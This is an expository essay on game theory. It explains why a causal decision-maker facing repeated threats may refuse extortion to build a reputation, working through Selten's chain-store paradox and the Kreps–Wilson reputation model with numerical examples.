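# Reputation in repeated games as a causal reason to resist threats

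## A single threat and the causal reasoner

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a repeated game, the same encounter happens several times, so a player's conduct in an early round can change what others expect of it later, which is roughly what its reputation is. The economists Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, and Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, used reputation to explain why a large firm might fight a small competitor at a loss. The same reasoning applies to extortion, since paying one extortionist may attract others and refusing may deter them.

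A causal reasoner judges its acts only by what they bring about, so it has no pride to defend and no principle against giving in to a threat. If it faces a threat once and knows that harm will follow a refusal, it will usually give in, because refusing would leave it worse off. Later encounters can give the same agent a reason to refuse.

### Causal decision theory

Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act whose causal consequences are best in expectation. To apply it, an agent multiplies the value of each outcome an act might have by the probability that the outcome would come about if the agent acted that way, then adds up the results. Rival theories also use a weighted sum but differ over the probabilities. A causal decision theorist counts an act's influence on an outcome but not the evidence the act provides for it.

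An act can be evidence of an outcome without causing it, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows. Two people in separate rooms must each decide whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. If the two think exactly alike and know it, one person's cooperation is excellent evidence that the other is cooperating too. But it doesn't cause the other to cooperate, since they have no contact, so causal decision theory recommends against cooperating.

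Once a threat has arrived, neither paying nor refusing can change the fact that it was made. A causal reasoner therefore takes the threat as given and compares the consequences of each reply.

### Threats and commitments

In a threat, one party (the threatener) demands something of another (the target) and announces harm if it does not get it. The target must either concede, by giving what is demanded, or refuse. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, uses the word only for cases where the threatener would prefer not to do what it announces if the occasion arose. Telling a trespasser that you will shoot is a threat in this sense because you would prefer not to shoot, whereas telling them that you will call the police is only a warning because you would want to call anyway.

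Extortion also differs from an ordinary hard bargain. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how to prevent threats, distinguishes the two by comparing each with what would have happened by default, though it acknowledges that the default is often hard to determine. A trade leaves both sides better off than the default, whereas an extortionist threatens to make the target worse off than the default unless the target gives in. The target would therefore prefer that the extortionist had never turned up.

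A committed threat is one that the threatener must carry out if the target refuses. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives an example called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She writes a program that will publish it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She can predict the victim perfectly, and she starts the program only if she foresees payment. A causal reasoner who receives her demand pays, because the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000.

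### One encounter in numbers

Suppose a threatener and a target meet once. The threatener decides whether to make a committed threat, and if it does, the target concedes or refuses.

| What happens | Threatener | Target | Target, with 2 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Threat, and the target concedes | 0.5 | −2 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target refuses | −0.5 | −3 | −1 |

The last column adds 2 to each of the target's payoffs. This changes no choice, because the differences between outcomes stay the same, and it puts the example into the form that Kreps and Wilson use for a contest between firms. In their game, a newcomer decides whether to enter a monopolist's market, and the monopolist then either acquiesces or fights. Entering corresponds to threatening, acquiescing to conceding, and fighting to refusing. The monopolist can stand in for the victim of extortion because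 the mathematics depends only on who moves when and what each outcome is worth.

Two numbers, a and b, describe the whole game. The target gains a, here 2, from meeting no threat rather than conceding to one. The threatener gains b, here 1/2, from a concession. Refusing leaves the target 1 worse off than conceding, and leaves the threatener with b − 1. Kreps and Wilson assume that a is greater than 1, so the target gains more by escaping a threat than it loses by refusing one. They also assume that b is between 0 and 1, so the threatener gains from a concession and loses from a refusal.

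Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, working from the last move to the first and assuming a best choice at each point. The target moves last. It gets 0 by conceding and −1 by refusing, so it concedes. The threatener can predict this, and it makes the threat because a successful threat gets it 0.5, while staying away gets it 0. The target ends up 2 units worse off than if the threatener had left it alone, although neither side misjudged the consequences of its own act.

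Now suppose that the threatener is sure the target would refuse. A threat would bring it −0.5, so it makes none, and the target keeps its 2. Certainty is more than the threatener needs. If it puts the probability of refusal at q, a threat is worth

(1 − q) × b + q × (b − 1) = b − q

to it on average, and it stays away once q is greater than b. In the example, a threatener who thinks refusal more likely than not will look for someone else.

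This gives the game a second Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither side could do better by changing only its own plan. The target plans to refuse, so the threatener stays away, and the target loses nothing by this plan because it never has to carry it out. Kreps and Wilson set this equilibrium aside as "imperfect" because it depends on the threatener expecting the target to refuse, even though the target would have no reason to refuse if a threat did arrive.

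The result is still uncomfortable, because a target that everyone expects to refuse does better than one that everyone expects to reason well. The philosopher Schwarz illustrates this in *On Functional Decision Theory* with Donald, who has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy, who has found out. If Donald refuses to pay and exposes the blackmail, both of them suffer, and Donald ends up worse off than if he had paid. Stormy knows this, so she has every reason to blackmail him. If she thought Donald was irrational enough to expose her, she would not blackmail him.

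Schwarz does not infer that Donald should refuse, and a causal decision theorist need not either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply that defenders of the theory can give in such cases: it can be rational to cultivate a disposition even though the act it later produces is irrational. In the example above, a causal reasoner that saw the threatener coming would give up anything less than 2 units for a device that visibly bound it to refuse, because buying the device would cause the threatener to stay away. Once the threat has arrived, the device is worthless, and a causal reasoner that never had the chance to buy one concedes.

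### Why a committed threat is the hard case

All of this assumes that harm follows refusal automatically. The game changes if the threatener can still back down after a refusal. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example with three moves. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and Alice can spend $500 to press a button that wipes out everything Bob has. She first demands $1,000 from Bob, then Bob decides whether to pay, and finally Alice decides whether to press the button.

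Backward induction now starts with Alice. If Bob has refused, pressing the button costs her $500 and gets her nothing, so she won't press it if she cares only about the money. Bob foresees this and refuses, so Alice has no reason to make the demand. Two causal reasoners who meet once, with no means of binding themselves, should therefore not make threats against each other that are costly to carry out. Ellsberg (1968) makes the general point in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* that a threat has "a certain built-in implausibility" because carrying it out is costly or irrational.

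Ellsberg lists four ways a threatener can get around this: making an irrevocable commitment, putting up a forfeit that is lost by backing down, leaving the target unsure what would be rational, and being or appearing irrational. Only an irrevocable commitment, or a forfeit large enough to amount to one, produces a committed threat. The other methods work by making the target doubt that it is dealing with someone like Alice.

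Causal decision theory allows a threatener to bind itself if it has a device for doing so. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that pure causal reasoners might be unable to commit to carrying out a threat. This is true of a mere resolution, which a causal reasoner would drop when the time came, but not of a program that nobody can stop or a contract with a third party. Schelling observes that the threatener has no incentive to carry out the threat either before or after the event, but does have an incentive to bind itself beforehand if it thinks the threat may succeed. If Alice rigs the button to go off at noon unless $1,000 arrives, Bob must choose between losing $1,000 and losing $10,000.

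Schelling describes the manoeuvre as leaving the other side the last clear chance to avert disaster, a phrase he takes from the law of accidents. A driver who is going too fast to stop leaves the decision to the driver who can still stop. So a target who intends to be stubborn must show it before the threatener commits. Schelling remarks that there is no use in being "incredulous, or out of town" when the messenger arrives with a committed threat.

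*The Blackmail Equation*, a forum post that sets out a model of Yudkowsky's, argues that it doesn't matter how much carrying out a threat would hurt the threatener, since a threat that succeeds is never carried out. In its example, a baron blackmails a countess over their affair. He gains 10 if she pays, and each of them loses 100 if he reveals it. The post argues that among perfect decision makers, the baron runs no risk by committing to reveal the affair, however much he would lose, because the countess will pay.

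But this depends on his being sure that she will give in. If he thinks she will refuse with probability q, committing gains him 10 − 110q on average, which is a loss once q exceeds one in eleven. The threatener in the running example tolerates any chance of refusal up to one in two. The more a threatener would lose by carrying out its threat, the less doubt is needed to deter it. A target that can create a little doubt in advance therefore has some protection even against threateners who can bind themselves.

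### Refusing because of one's procedure, and refusing because of what comes next

Functional decision theory offers one way to refuse the committed threat. On this view, one should choose as if deciding what one's decision procedure outputs wherever anyone runs or predicts it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail case, an agent that follows the theory reasons, even after receiving the letter, that if its procedure led it to pay, the blackmailer would have foreseen this and started the program. She would not have started it if she had foreseen refusal. The agent refuses because it would be better off if the program had never been started.

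The predictor need not be perfect. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, still less than the $1,000 cost of always paying. An error rate above one in a thousand would make paying the better policy. In the running example, refusing is better as long as a refuser would be threatened less than two-thirds of the time. This reasoning doesn't require an audience or a second encounter, though philosophers dispute whether it can be rational to refuse when no one will learn of it.

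The argument gives a causal reasoner no reason to refuse, because refusing now does not change what the blackmailer predicted. The prospect of a later encounter can give it a reason. If someone who might threaten it tomorrow sees it refuse today and therefore expects another refusal, that expectation is a consequence of today's refusal, so the causal reasoner takes it into account. Refusing leaves the target worse off by 1 today, and preventing one later threat is worth 2. If the target cares about both days equally, it should therefore refuse whenever doing so reduces the chance of that later threat by more than 50 percentage points.

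The argument applies only to threateners that respond to expected refusal. The threatener in the example does, because it loses 0.5 when the target refuses. If b were greater than 1, the threatener would gain from carrying out the threat, so it would be better off making the threat even if the target were certain to refuse. A reputation for refusing also does not help against a threatener that has already committed itself, or one that ignores the target's past behavior.

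Even a threatener who sees a refusal and cares about it needs some reason to treat it as a sign that the target will refuse again. Reinhard Selten's repeated version of the monopolist's game, in which every player knows how many encounters remain, casts doubt on whether such a reason exists.

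## The chain-store paradox

Selten (1974) set out the game in *The chain store paradox*, a working paper that he published in a journal four years later. A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns and no competition in any of them. Each town has one potential competitor, and the 20 competitors decide one after another whether to open a shop. If a competitor enters, the chain store either tolerates it or starts a price war. Everyone sees every decision, so the competitor in the ninth town knows what happened in the first eight.

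Selten warns in the abstract of *The Chain Store Paradox* that this story is only a convenient way to describe the game and should not be taken as a model of a real situation. A story about a target that meets 20 threateners in turn describes the game just as well.

| In Selten's story | As a threat | Chain store (target) | Competitor (threatener) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The competitor stays out | No threat | 5 | 1 |
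| It enters, and the chain store tolerates it | Threat, and the target concedes | 2 | 2 |
| It enters, and the chain store fights | Threat, and the target refuses | 0 | 0 |

The chain store wants the largest total payoff over all 20 towns, while each competitor cares only about its own town. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, notes that only each player's ranking of the outcomes matters, not the exact payoffs. The chain store most prefers that the competitor stay out and least prefers a price war. The competitor most prefers that the chain store tolerate its entry, but would rather stay out than face a price war.

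The two cases differ in who causes the other side's loss. A chain store that fights cuts its own prices to make the newcomer lose money. When a target refuses, the threatener carries out its commitment to harm the target, and doing so hurts the threatener too. But the players' rankings of the outcomes do not depend on who causes the loss. A price war is the worst outcome for both firms, and a refused threat is the worst outcome for both target and threatener. The comparison would fail only if the threatener lost nothing when the target refused.

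Selten's payoffs also fit the form Kreps and Wilson use. Subtracting 2 from the chain store's payoffs and halving the results gives 1.5 if the competitor stays out, 0 if the chain store tolerates entry and −1 if it fights. Subtracting 1 from the competitor's payoffs and halving the results gives 0, 0.5 and −0.5 for the same three outcomes. So a is 1.5 and b is 0.5. The running example has the same b, but its a is 2.

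### Working back from the last town

If the competitor in the 20th town enters, the chain store gets 2 by tolerating it and 0 by fighting. There are no later competitors to deter, so the chain store tolerates the entry. The competitor can work this out beforehand, so it enters and gets 2 instead of the 1 it would get by staying out. None of this depends on what happened in the first 19 towns.

In the 19th town, a fight would again cost the chain store 2. The last competitor will enter whatever happens there, so the chain store can't recover this loss by keeping that competitor out and earning 5 instead of 2 in the 20th town. The chain store therefore tolerates entry in the 19th town too, and the competitor there, foreseeing this, enters. The same reasoning applies to the 18th town, and so on back to the first, so all 20 competitors enter and the chain store never fights.

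A long record of fighting makes no difference to this argument. Milgrom and Roberts point out that even if the chain store had fought every competitor so far, the next one would still expect it to give way. That competitor would remain certain that the chain store would never fight, despite having seen it fight repeatedly.

Milgrom and Roberts trace this result to common knowledge. The last competitor needs to know only that the chain store prefers tolerating to fighting. The 19th needs to know that the chain store knows that the last competitor knows this. Each step back adds two levels, so the first competitor's decision depends on 39 nested levels of "knows that".

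The number of towns does not matter as long as everybody knows it. Dilmé and Kolb (2026), in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, state that however many times the game repeats, as long as the number is finite, every competitor enters in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if each player's plan is the best one from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, points out that a plan to fight every time, with no competitor entering, fails this test, just as the plan to refuse did in the single encounter.

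By this reasoning, a target of extortion gives in to every threat. In the running example, it loses 2 to each of the 20 threateners, or 40 in all, and refusing the first would only raise its total loss to 41.

### The deterrence theory

Selten contrasted this argument with a rival "deterrence theory". Under this theory, the chain store should fight early entrants to deter later ones, and give in only when too few towns remain to make fighting worthwhile.

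In Selten's illustration, the chain store decides to fight anyone who enters in the first 17 towns and tolerate entry in the last three. If it tolerated every entry, it would earn 20 × 2 = 40. If its policy keeps out all of the first 17 competitors, it earns 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Even if ten of them test the policy and meet a price war, it earns 10 × 0 + 7 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 41, which is still more than 40. An eleventh fight would reduce the total to 36.

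Trockel imagines a chain store that fights the first seven competitors and thereby keeps out the next nine. It has then earned 45 with four towns left, already more than it would have earned by tolerating everyone.

The arithmetic is similar for threats. In the running example, a target that plans to refuse the first 17 threateners and concede to the last three comes out ahead even if 11 of the first 17 make threats and only six stay away.

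All of these totals assume that competitors respond to the fights they see, but according to the induction argument, they will not. The same argument weakens the plan to give in only at the end. If everyone knows that the chain store will tolerate entry in the last three towns, a fight in the 17th cannot keep anyone out, so the chain store has no reason to fight there either. That reasoning then applies to the 16th town. Selten conceded this in a passage that *Isomorphic Strategy Spaces in Game Theory* (2013) reproduces, where he writes that only the induction theory is correct as game theory and that the argument cannot be confined to the last few periods.

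He nevertheless found the deterrence theory much more convincing. If he had to play as the chain store, he would follow it, and he "would be very surprised if it failed to work". He had met nobody who said they would do otherwise. In his experience, people with mathematical training accepted the logic of the induction argument but refused to act on it. He expected deterrence to work even if all the players knew that the others understood the argument well.

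In *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox*, Kaneko and Ishikawa (2023) describe the chain-store paradox as a clash between an authoritative theory and people's responses to it, rather than a contradiction within the theory. Selten's evidence for those responses was his own inclination and conversations with friends and colleagues. Economists have since observed people playing the game in laboratories.

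### Three levels of decision making

Selten's explanation was that people do not make decisions by reasoning alone. He distinguished three levels at which a person can reach a decision:

- **Routine.** The person does what has worked in similar situations before, using rough and sometimes poor standards of similarity.
- **Imagination.** The person pictures how events would probably unfold after each choice, much as a computer simulation might.
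- **Reasoning.** The person deliberately analyses the situation, using a simplified model whose assumptions come from imagination.

In Selten's account, the routine level always produces a decision. A person may also use one or both of the higher levels, imagination and reasoning, and these may produce different decisions. The person then chooses among them at the routine level. A player can therefore find no fault in the induction argument and still fight the first competitor. The player imagines that a price war would frighten the others, and may have learned from experience to trust imagination over a long chain of deductions.

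Selten considered a different remedy for the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate and backward induction implies that they never should. He thought one could assume that players in that game come to value its outcomes differently as they play. He found this assumption less satisfactory for the chain-store game, so he turned to limits on rationality.

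The three levels describe how people decide. They give a causal reasoner no reason to distrust a valid argument, but they do affect how it should expect others to behave. If the people threatening it rely on routine and imagination, refusing one may deter the next, and it should count that among the consequences of refusing. The induction argument applies to a target whose threateners all carry the induction through and know that the target does too.

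### Rosenthal's objection to certainty

Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, kept backward induction but rejected the usual assumption that players are certain how others will choose. In his example, you can take a fixed sum of money or let a stranger choose between two outcomes: nothing for either of you, or a million dollars for you and one dollar for the stranger. A stranger who wants the dollar will give you the million. Yet when Rosenthal asked people what fixed sum would be just as good as letting the stranger choose, they always named less than a million, even after he assured them that the stranger was very sensible.

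He concluded that a player should treat another player's future moves like the weather and assign a probability to each. The other player might make a mistake, might not think the problem worth the effort, or might have a different idea of what is rational. The player should then work backwards as before, using these probabilities in place of certainties.

In backward induction, a small doubt about the last move can have a growing effect on earlier moves. Rosenthal showed this with a game in which two players take turns to stop or continue. Both do better if the game goes on for a long time, but at each turn the player to move would rather stop than have the other stop next. If players are certain to choose the better option, backward induction implies that the first player stops at once. Rosenthal instead assumed that players are more likely to choose the better option the larger its advantage.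 At the last move, stopping is better by 1 unit, and he put its probability at 90%. The 10% chance of continuing reduces the advantage of stopping at the previous move to 0.7 units, and the probability of stopping there to 78%. Continuing becomes steadily more likely at earlier moves, and it becomes certain before the backward reasoning reaches the first move.

Rosenthal expected the same thing to happen in the chain-store game, with most of the competitors staying out, but he did not show the calculation. Doubt about the chain store helps it only under a further assumption, that a fight makes later competitors think another fight more likely. In the stopping game, a player who continues gives both players access to larger payoffs, but in the chain-store game, the payoffs in the 20th town are the same whatever happened in the 19th. Suppose the last competitor puts the chance of a price war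 at 10%, whether or not it has just seen one. A fight in the 19th town then keeps nobody out, so the chain store still has no reason to fight there.

If refusals do have that effect, it can be small and still make refusing worthwhile. The 50-percentage-point threshold in the running example applied to a target with only one more threat ahead. A target facing the first of 20 threats has 19 more to come, and it gains overall if refusing makes each of them 2.7 percentage points less likely. So a threatener who sees an early refusal has some reason to think that the target will refuse again, since a reputation is most valuable to the target when many threats lie ahead. Kreps and Wilson, and Milgrom and Roberts, make this precise with models that specify what threateners are unsure about.

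Trockel looked for a way to resolve the paradox without such doubt. He observed that the chain store could choose its response before knowing whether the competitor would enter, since the response takes effect only if the competitor enters. If the game is played in this order, deterrence is an equilibrium even though all the players know each other's payoffs. The chain store chooses to fight, and the competitor expects this without seeing it and stays out. The choice to fight therefore never takes effect and doesn't lower the chain store's payoff.

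This escape fails if there is any chance that the competitor will enter by mistake, because the chain store then does better in that round by choosing to tolerate entry. A causal reasoner is in the same position if it decides in advance how to respond to a threat but cannot show the threatener its decision. It is indifferent between refusing and conceding only if it is sure that nobody will threaten it.

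### A series with no known last round

The simplest way to avoid the paradox is to remove the last town from the game. If another round is always possible, backward induction has no final round to start from. Milgrom and Roberts observe that a chain store facing an endless series of competitors can credibly threaten to fight, even if everyone knows all the payoffs.

The induction argument can fail even if the series doesn't go on for ever. Rasmusen distinguishes a game that has the same chance of ending after every round from one that will end at some unknown time before a fixed date. In the first, the expected number of remaining rounds stays the same throughout. If there is a fixed date, the time remaining shrinks towards zero and the induction argument applies again.

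Deterrence can work when there is no last round. Suppose everyone expects threateners to leave the target alone if it has never conceded, and every threatener to make a threat if it has. They also expect the target to refuse any threat if it has never conceded, and to concede every time if it has.

Nobody gains by departing from this pattern. A threatener who approaches a target with a clean record loses 0.5, so it stays away. A target that has already conceded gains nothing by refusing, because the next threatener will come regardless. That leaves a target with a clean record that unexpectedly receives a threat. Let ρ be its discount factor, the weight it gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. If it concedes, it gets 0 now and 0 in every later round. If it refuses, it gets −1 now and a in every later round, which is worth

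−1 + ρa / (1 − ρ).

Refusing is at least as good as conceding if ρ is at least 1 / (1 + a). This threshold is one-third in the running example and 0.4 with Selten's payoffs. Below it, fighting is never worthwhile, however long the series, as Dilmé and Kolb note for their version of the game. The discount factor ρ can also stand for the chance that there will be another round. If a perfectly patient target thinks each round has a 10% chance of being the last, its ρ is 0.9. Refusing then lowers its current payoff by 1 and protects future payoffs worth 18.

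Suppose instead that every threatener makes a threat whatever the target has done before, and that the target always concedes. Nobody gains by departing from this pattern either. Refusing would lower the target's payoff by 1 and would not change what the next threatener does. This equilibrium exists however patient the target is.

Many other equilibria lie between these two. For instance, the target might concede in every second round and refuse in the rounds between. Threateners would then threaten only in the rounds when the target is due to concede, but if it ever conceded in one of the others, they would threaten in every round from then on. In the running example this is an equilibrium if ρ is at least 0.58. Rasmusen presents the general result, called the folk theorem because its origin is uncertain. If the players are patient enough and the game is unlikely to end soon, almost any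 pattern of behavior can be part of some subgame-perfect equilibrium. The range is narrower when each threatener plays only once, since each must then do what is best for it in that round, but constant deterrence and constant concession both remain equilibria.

The contrast with a finite series is also suspiciously sharp. Suppose a series has a 10% chance of ending after each round, and a new rule says it must stop after 1,000 rounds. The chance of reaching that limit is far less than one in a trillion. Yet if the rule is common knowledge, deterrence stops being an equilibrium and the target concedes from the first round. Rosenthal thought that a real firm would behave much the same early in a long finite series as in an endless one. If he was right, removing the last round cannot fully explain deterrence.

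The effect of a refusal depends on what threateners already expect, which is a problem for the causal reasoner. With a ρ of 0.9, refusing gains it 17 overall if they follow the deterrence pattern, and loses it 1 if they would threaten it regardless. If these were the only possibilities, it should refuse whenever it gave the deterrence pattern a probability above 1 in 18, but it cannot work out that probability from the payoffs. Receiving a threat is evidence against the deterrence pattern, because under that pattern nobody threatens a target that has never conceded. The target would have a stronger reason to refuse if threateners were unsure how much it loses by refusing, because they could then learn something from seeing it refuse.

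## How doubt about the target makes refusal pay

If threateners are certain that a target loses by refusing, they learn nothing from seeing it refuse. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9* of an MIT course, points out that after a hundred price wars, the prediction that the chain store will give in has failed a hundred times. A sensible competitor would start to suspect that it had misjudged the chain store.

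In Kreps and Wilson's model, threateners begin with a small doubt about whether the target loses by refusing. However small the doubt, an ordinary target will refuse any threat in all but the last few rounds of a long enough series.

### Two types of target

As in Selten's game, the target meets one threatener in each round, and each threatener has seen all the earlier rounds. The letter n stands for the number of rounds left, including the current one, so n is 1 in the last round.

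The target is one of two types. An ordinary target has the payoffs of the running example. It gets a if no threat comes, 0 if it concedes and −1 if it refuses. A tough target also gets a if no threat comes, but it gets 0 if it refuses and −1 if it concedes, so it would refuse even in a single encounter. Only the target knows its type, and the threateners initially believe it is tough with probability p.

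A target might be tough for ordinary reasons. Kreps and Wilson suggest that outsiders may misjudge a firm's costs, or that the firm may enjoy a fight. A victim of blackmail may care less about the secret than the blackmailer thinks.

The target's reputation is the current value of p. Economists also use the word more loosely, as Mailath and Samuelson (2013) explain in *Reputations in Repeated Games*. When a game repeats endlessly, economists may say that a player "maintains a reputation" if it follows an equilibrium in which others would punish any departure. In Kreps and Wilson's model, by contrast, threateners are unsure of a fact about the target, and the target's conduct is evidence about it.

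### What a refusal proves

Threateners use Bayes' rule to update p after a refusal. They divide the probability that a target is tough and refuses by the probability that any target refuses. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 targets are tough and all of them refuse, and that a third of the 900 ordinary targets also refuse. Then 100 of the 400 refusals come from tough targets, so a refusal raises p from 1/10 to 1/4.

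How much a refusal shows about a target depends on how often ordinary targets refuse. If they never did, one refusal would prove that a target was tough, and later threateners would leave it alone. But then, as Wolitzky notes, an ordinary target would want to refuse in the first round. If ordinary targets always refused, a refusal would show nothing, so refusing would be a waste near the end of the series, when a low p no longer deters anyone. So in the last few rounds, neither extreme can be an equilibrium.

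Kreps and Wilson solve the game with their own concept, sequential equilibrium, which consists of a plan for each player and beliefs for every point in the game. Each player's plan must be the best one for that player from every point onwards, as in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but given the player's beliefs as well as the others' plans. The beliefs must follow from the plans by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

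The second condition doesn't determine what threateners would believe after a concession in a round where both types would refuse. Such a concession has probability zero, so applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero. Kreps and Wilson therefore have to specify those beliefs separately, and they assume that any concession convinces threateners for good that the target is ordinary.

### Working back from the last round

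In the last round, an ordinary target concedes because no later threatener is watching, and a tough target refuses. The threatener therefore expects a refusal with probability p. The expected payoff from making a threat is b − p, so the threatener makes the threat if p is less than b and stays away if p is greater than b.

With two rounds left, an ordinary target that has received a threat wants p to be high enough to deter the last threatener. If p is greater than b, the target refuses for certain. Refusing leaves p unchanged, since both types would refuse, but conceding would reduce it to zero. By refusing, the target gives up 1 now and gains a in the last round.

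Suppose that p is less than b. If the ordinary target always refused, a refusal would leave p unchanged and the last threatener would still make its threat, so the target would do better to concede. If it always conceded, a refusal would prove toughness, so it would do better to refuse. In the only equilibrium, it refuses just often enough that a refusal raises p to exactly b. The last threatener is then indifferent between making its threat and staying away, and it stays away with probability 1/a. An ordinary target that refuses loses 1 now and gains a with probability 1/a, so on average it does as well as if it had conceded and is willing to choose at random.

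By Bayes' rule, a refusal raises p to b if the overall chance of a refusal, counting both types, is p/b. With two rounds left, the threatener stays away if p/b is greater than b, or equivalently if p is greater than b². The same calculation gives a threshold of b³ with three rounds left, and the exponent rises by one for each earlier round.

In full, the equilibrium with n rounds left is as follows:

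- The threatener stays away if p is greater than bⁿ and makes a threat if p is less than bⁿ. If they are equal, it stays away with probability 1/a.
- A tough target always refuses.
- An ordinary target concedes in the last round. In earlier rounds, it refuses for certain if p is at least bⁿ⁻¹. If p is lower, it refuses with probability (1 − bⁿ⁻¹)p / ((1 − p)bⁿ⁻¹).
- If no threat comes, p stays the same. If the target refuses, p rises to bⁿ⁻¹, or stays the same if it was already higher. If the target concedes, p falls to 0 and stays there.

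Because b is less than 1, bⁿ shrinks quickly as n grows. A reputation too weak to deter anyone in the last round can therefore deter everyone earlier. A single concession ends this protection, because threateners then know the target is ordinary, and Selten's induction argument applies to all the remaining rounds.

### One chance in ten

Kreps and Wilson trace the game for p = 1/10 and b = 1/2. The table adds a = 2 from the running example. The last two rows assume that the target has received a threat in every round since the third from last and has refused every one.

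| Rounds left | p | Does a threat come? | Chance that an ordinary target would refuse | Chance that the threatener gives to a refusal | p after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1/10 | No | 1 | 1 | 1/10 |
| 4 | 1/10 | No | 7/9 | 4/5 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/10 | Yes | 1/3 | 2/5 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | Half the time | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | Half the time | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

While five or more rounds remain, even an ordinary target would certainly refuse, so nobody threatens it. With four left, an ordinary target might give in, but the chance of refusal is still 80%, and the threatener makes no threat when that chance is above 50%.

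The first threat comes with three rounds left. An ordinary target refuses it with probability 1/3, so the overall chance of refusal is 40% and the threat is worth 0.1 to the threatener on average. If the target concedes, both remaining threateners make threats and it concedes to them too. If it refuses, p rises to 1/4.

The threatener with two rounds left is then indifferent and makes a threat with probability 1/2. If it stays away, p is still 1/4 in the last round, which is too low to deter the last threatener, and an ordinary target concedes. If it makes a threat, an ordinary target again refuses with probability 1/3, and a refusal raises p to 1/2. The last threatener then makes a threat with probability 1/2. If it does, an ordinary target concedes and a tough one refuses.

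So in a series of 20 rounds, the first 17 pass without a threat. Selten's illustration of the deterrence theory also divided the series after round 17. An ordinary target can expect a total of 34, compared with 0 if everyone knew it was ordinary. If a concession is counted as a loss of 2, the target expects to lose 6 instead of 40.

It also earns the 34 without refusing anything in those 17 rounds. Milgrom and Roberts point this out in their model, where a firm rarely has to fight because the prospect of a fight keeps most competitors out. Observers may therefore see few refusals when a reputation is strong.

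### How little doubt is enough

Kreps and Wilson also consider a target that threateners think has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being tough. Halving 1 ten times gives 1/1,024, just below one in a thousand, so threateners stay away while at least ten rounds remain. With exactly ten left, threateners put the chance of a refusal at 51%. With more than ten left, an ordinary target would certainly refuse.

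Such a small doubt is enough because each refused threat multiplies it. A threatener makes a threat only if it thinks the chance of a refusal is at most b. By Bayes' rule, a refusal then multiplies p by at least 1/b, so p at least doubles in the example. If p starts at one in a thousand, it can't double ten times without exceeding 1. Only a limited number of threateners can therefore ever find a threat worth making, and that limit doesn't depend on the length of the series.

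The number of remaining rounds needed to deter threateners depends on b. With the same one-in-a-thousand doubt, it is five if b is 0.2 and 66 if b is 0.9. Threateners that gain a lot from a concession, compared with what they lose from a refusal, are harder to deter.

The next table gives an ordinary target's average payoff per round in the running example. The most it could get is 2, which would mean that nobody ever threatened it.

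| Initial chance that the target is tough | 20 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.70 | 1.94 | 1.99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.10 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0 | 1.42 | 1.94 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the series grows longer, the average approaches *a* for any positive *p* but stays at 0 if *p* is 0, which Kreps and Wilson describe as a discontinuity. The doubt *p* has to be fixed first, and the series then has to be long enough for that *p*. In a series of 20 rounds, a doubt smaller than about one in a million gives an ordinary target no protection.

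A target can also try to raise p in advance. Economists had asked how a firm could make fighting its best response when a competitor arrived, for example by building extra capacity. Kreps and Wilson point out that in a repeated game the firm only has to make fighting possible and, if it can, lead competitors to think it more likely that fighting would be its best response. In the running example with 20 rounds, raising p from one in a thousand to one in ten brings six more rounds without a threat, which is worth 12 to an ordinary target. A device that might bind the target to refuse could therefore be worth buying even if threateners doubted that it worked.

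### The calculation at each step

Suppose that p is 1/10 and the first of 20 threateners makes a threat by mistake. If an ordinary target concedes, it gets 0 now and in every later round, because every later threatener will make a threat. If it refuses, it gets −1 now, 2 in each of the next 16 rounds, and an average of 0 in the last three, so refusing is better by 31.

With five rounds left, refusing loses the target 1 but protects one further round, so refusing is better by 1 overall. With two, three or four rounds left, refusing and conceding are equally good, and in the last round conceding is better by 1. The target never makes a choice that would leave it worse off from that point on.

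So an agent that follows causal decision theory can carry out this plan without binding itself and without caring what anyone predicted. An early refusal helps the target because a concession would have made threateners think it less tough. The refusal itself does not raise their estimate of its toughness, since they expected both types to refuse.

The argument assumes that a is greater than 1, which means the target gains more from one round without a threat than it loses by refusing once. Kreps and Wilson report that a smaller a complicates the last rounds, but an ordinary target still refuses if enough rounds remain. The number needed can be large. In the mechanical blackmail case, refusing costs a thousand times as much as paying, so the victim would have to escape about a thousand later demands to make up for one refusal.

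Impatience has a similar effect. Kreps and Wilson find that if the discount factor ρ is greater than 1/a (1/2 in the running example), only the odds of the threateners' coin tosses change. If ρ is less than 1/(1 + a) (1/3 in the example), an ordinary target concedes to the first threat it receives, so threateners stay away only if p is greater than b, as in a single encounter. For values in between, threateners still stay away while many rounds remain.

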